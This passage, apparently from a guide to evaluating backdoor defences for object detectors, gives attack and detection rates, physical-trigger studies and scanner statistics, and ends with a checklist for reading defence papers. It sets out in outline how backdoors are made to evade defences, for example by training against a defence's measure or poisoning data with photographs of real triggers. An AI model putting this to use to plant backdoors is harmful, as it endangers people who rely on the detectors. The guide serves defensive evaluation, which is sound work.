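All three detectors, not just FCOS, kept many correct boxes under Chan and colleagues' misclassification attack. On COCO, each reported the target class for more than 99% of triggered objects, but FCOS still reported the correct class for 76% of them, DINO for 58% and Faster R-CNN for 45%. At least 44% of the objects in each test therefore had both a correct and a false box. Under the *BadDet+* attack, the detectors reported the correct class for only 2% to 3% of objects.

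The tester needs the true detection rate from both before and after a repair. FCOS had a rate of 76% before any repair, so the same rate afterwards would not show a recovery.

A low attack success rate doesn't show that the model detects the object again. Suppose a backdoor makes a detector label stop signs as speed-limit signs, and a tester tries two defences on 200 stop signs with the trigger.

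| What the detector reports | No defence | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign only | 10 | 170 | 30 |
| Both signs | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Speed-limit sign only | 170 | 10 | 10 |
| Neither | 10 | 10 | 160 |
| Attack success rate | 90% | 10% | 5% |
| True detection rate | 10% | 90% | 15% |

Defence B has the lower attack success rate, but it has turned a misclassification attack into something close to a disappearance attack, so a car using it would drive past most of the stop signs.

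For disappearance attacks, the two rates add up to 100% under the definition in *BadDet+*, so either one is enough. For generation attacks, the tester should check that the false box is gone and that real objects near the trigger are still detected.

### Test clean inputs, class by class

A defence can also damage a model's ordinary performance without changing the average much. If a repair reduces the average precision of one of COCO's 80 classes from 0.60 to zero, mAP falls by only 0.0075, and differences of that size are normal. In the *BadDet+* tests, the clean mAP of FCOS ranged from 0.353 to 0.380 depending on the disappearance attack. In a 19-class segmentation model, losing a class with an IoU of 0.60 would lower mIoU by about 0.03, which is easier to notice but still looks small. The tester should report the accuracy of every class, or at least the largest fall in any class.

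Averages over video frames can also hide long runs of misses. If a detector misses a pedestrian in 30 of 300 frames, the failure rate is 10% whether the misses are scattered or consecutive. At 30 frames a second, 30 consecutive misses last one second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres. The longest run of misses is therefore worth reporting too.

The clean tests should include models that never had a backdoor, since a cautious defender may repair or monitor those as well. They should also include harmless objects that resemble a trigger. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World*, Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) used a blue T-shirt as the trigger and also filmed people in shirts of the same style in other colours. A run-time defence that flagged all of those shirts would raise too many false alarms to be of much use on a street.

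### Vary the trigger

Some backdoors respond only to triggers very similar to those in training. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained DETR detectors to label every object as a person when a patch appeared in the top-left corner. When they moved the patch through a grid of 144 positions covering the image, average success was only about 4% for patches between 10 and 40 pixels wide. Within the 80-pixel square at the corner, average success ranged from 13% for a 10-pixel patch to 51% for a 50-pixel one. A detector trained with a 50-pixel patch responded to that size 76% or 87% of the time, depending on how the researchers inserted the patch, and less often when they resized it.

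Align has the same weakness. It hid 51% to 62% of objects when the trigger was the size used in training, but 32% to 38% when Dunnett and colleagues scaled the trigger to each object. Training with triggers of random sizes removed nearly all of this difference. The trigger's colour mattered less. Four other designs tested on traffic signs usually had higher attack success than the blue square, by at most 13 percentage points.

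A tester should run the attack on the undefended model at every trigger position and size used in the test. Otherwise, the defence could be credited with stopping a trigger that would have failed anyway. The test should also include at least one backdoor trained to work at many trigger positions and sizes, because attackers can build these and defenders need to know whether the defence works in harder cases.

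### Physical triggers

Digital tests paste the trigger into an image, so they leave out the effects of distance, glare and camera blur. Whether results carry over to real objects seems to depend on the task and on how the attacker trained the model. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, a 2020 study of face recognition, found that wearing a real object could set off a backdoor trained on images with that object digitally added. Existing defences were ineffective against the study's physical triggers. In *Just Rotate it*, a 2022 study that used an object's rotation as the trigger, photographs of rotated stop signs gave results similar to the digital tests for most angles, but at 15 degrees attack success on the sign classifiers dropped by roughly 15% to 40%.

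Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors*, report that ordinary digital poisoning, which works on classifiers, does not produce effective attacks on detectors in the real world. Their test set has 44 videos with more than 32,000 frames. In some, a car moving at 30 to 80 km/h films traffic signs from 10 to 60 metres away. In others, a drone films cars from 20 metres above. The triggers are a Post-it note and three kinds of sticker, and the lighting varies. Doan and colleagues also describe their own attack, MORPHING, which succeeded under these conditions, and they found existing defences ill-equipped to stop it.

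Dunnett and colleagues later used the traffic-sign data from that study to test detectors trained with digital blue squares. The table shows how two misclassification attacks performed on the real signs, averaged over three trigger placements. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the true detection rate.

| Detector | Chan and colleagues' attack | *BadDet+* |
|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 80%, 81% | 85%, 44% |
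| Faster R-CNN | 94%, 99% | 90%, 27% |
| DINO | 80%, 22% | 82%, 19% |
| YOLOv5 | 82%, 22% | 68%, 31% |

The first attack's results on FCOS and Faster R-CNN support Doan and colleagues' conclusion, because these detectors usually reported the correct sign as well as the false one. The results on DINO and YOLOv5 contradict it, because digital poisoning alone replaced the correct sign most of the time.

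Disappearance attacks lost more of their strength on real signs. The *BadDet+* attack hid 93% to 98% of signs in digital tests and 60% to 85% of real ones. Luo and colleagues' attack hid at most 38% of the real signs. MORPHING hid 8% to 55%, much less than its original description suggests, although Dunnett and colleagues had adapted it to hide signs of every class.

Other physical attacks work very well. Ma and colleagues bought their shirts online for about $3.50 each and poisoned the training data with photographs of people wearing them. The shirt hid its wearer from three one-stage detectors more than 98% of the time on average in nearly all of six general scenarios. Data poisoning alone succeeded only 3% of the time against Faster R-CNN, but an attacker who also changed the training loss succeeded up to 94% of the time on average. Distance and lighting affected success the most. In *Physical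 Backdoor*, Yin et al. (2024) attacked detectors for thermal cameras at a traffic intersection and in a car park. Their success rate reached 98.4%, about the same as in their digital tests.

Ma and colleagues' attack probably succeeded largely because the model was trained on photographs of the real trigger, so it learned how the shirt looks through a camera. A defence tested only on digital triggers has therefore not been tested against the strongest physical attacks. The attack's success rate without the defence matters in physical tests too, because a defence may pass only because the trigger rarely worked.

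### Let the attacker adapt

Abbasi and colleagues stress in their survey that researchers should evaluate claims about defences under adaptive attacks. If the attacker controls training, the tester can

1. write whatever the defence measures as an extra penalty in the training loss;
2. train several backdoored models with different weights on that penalty;
3. run the defence on each, with its settings unchanged;
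4. report the attack success rate, the detection rate and the clean accuracy together for every model.

The most dangerous model is often one whose backdoor succeeds less often but is harder to detect. Suppose one backdoor works on 98% of triggered images and the defence catches 90% of them, while another works on 75% and the defence catches 10%. If attack success and detection are independent, the first backdoor succeeds undetected on about 10% of triggered images and the second on about 68%.

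An attacker who can only poison data can still choose a different trigger, though they can't add a penalty to the training loss. The tester should try simple changes to the trigger before elaborate ones, since a plain white square was enough to weaken ODPure.

Claims that an attack defeats a defence need the same care. Zhao and colleagues state that their umbrella backdoor evades three defences, including Django. They argue convincingly that Django's search assumes a small, visible trigger, but they give no detection rate for it.

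### Count the cost

In their survey, Abbasi and colleagues recommend reporting a defence's computing time, its true and false alarm rates, and any damage to clean inputs. False alarms are easier to judge per hour than as a percentage. At 30 frames a second, a 0.1% false alarm rate means 108 false alarms an hour if each frame counts separately.

The drawbacks of a defence also include the clean data and access it requires. A repair that needs 1,000 labelled images may be easy for a car manufacturer and impossible for a small company that downloaded its detector. When two defences have different requirements, a fair comparison gives both the same images and similar computing time.

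### How many models a scanner test needs

For a scanner, each model counts as one test case, and training models is expensive, so the samples are small. In several of Wang and colleagues' tests, DistScan found all 18 backdoored detectors. This doesn't mean that it would find every such backdoor. If its real detection rate is $p$ and the models are independent, the chance of finding all 18 is $p^{18}$. That chance falls to 5% when

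$$p=0.05^{1/18}\approx 0.85$$

so the one-sided 95% lower bound on the detection rate is about 85%. The table gives the bound for other results.

| Backdoored models found | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|
| 15 of 18 | 62% |
| 18 of 18 | 85% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% |
| 299 of 299 | 99% |

The same calculation applies to false alarms. A scanner that flags none of 18 clean models could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 15%. If 10 of every 1,000 downloaded detectors had a backdoor, a scanner with that rate would flag about 150 clean detectors and at most 10 backdoored ones.

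These bounds apply only to backdoors like those in the test. For each model, Wang and colleagues randomly chose the poisoning rate and the trigger's pattern, size and placement, which gives more variety than 18 copies of one attack. But the result provides little evidence about triggers outside that range, such as an umbrella held overhead.

Frame counts can make video tests seem larger than they are, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Doan and colleagues' 32,000 frames come from 44 videos, and Zhao and colleagues' 17,100 come from nine videos. The number of separate scenes is a better guide to how far the results generalise.

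A small sample is less of a problem when a defence fails badly. Detector Cleanse caught five of Zhao and colleagues' 30 triggered samples in one test. If those samples were independent, the upper bound on its detection rate would be 32%, which is still far too low to rely on.

### Set thresholds on separate models

A sound test uses one group of models to develop the method, a second to set the threshold and a third to measure the result. This avoids thresholds that make the results look too good, as in DistScan's main comparison.

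The second group can consist of clean models only. The tester can set the threshold at the highest score among $n$ clean models. A new clean model from the same population is equally likely to rank anywhere among the $n+1$ scores, so the chance that it scores highest and causes a false alarm is $1/(n+1)$ on average. This is 5.3% with 18 clean models, and reducing it to 1% requires 99 clean models. The calculation no longer holds if the new model has a different design or training set.

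The same rule applies to every other setting, including the learning rate of a repair and the number of images in a scan. For a run-time defence, testing the same detector on separate images isn't enough, because the threshold may suit only that detector. The tester should set the threshold on some detectors and measure the result on others.

### A checklist for reading a defence paper

- How often did each attack succeed without the defence, and how often did the same trigger cause errors in a clean model?
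- Does the paper give both the attack success rate and the true detection rate, before and after the defence?
- Does it count affected objects, pixels or clips, or does it infer the harm from mAP or mIoU?
- What happened to the worst class on clean inputs, and what did the defence do to models without a backdoor?
- Did the researchers vary the trigger's position, size and type, and check that each version still worked?
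- Did they film real triggers, and in how many separate scenes?
- Did an attacker who knew the defence try to evade it, and how much attack success remained?
- How many independently trained models are behind each percentage?
- Which models or images did the researchers use to choose the threshold and other settings?
- How much time, clean data and access does the defence need, and on what hardware did they measure the time?
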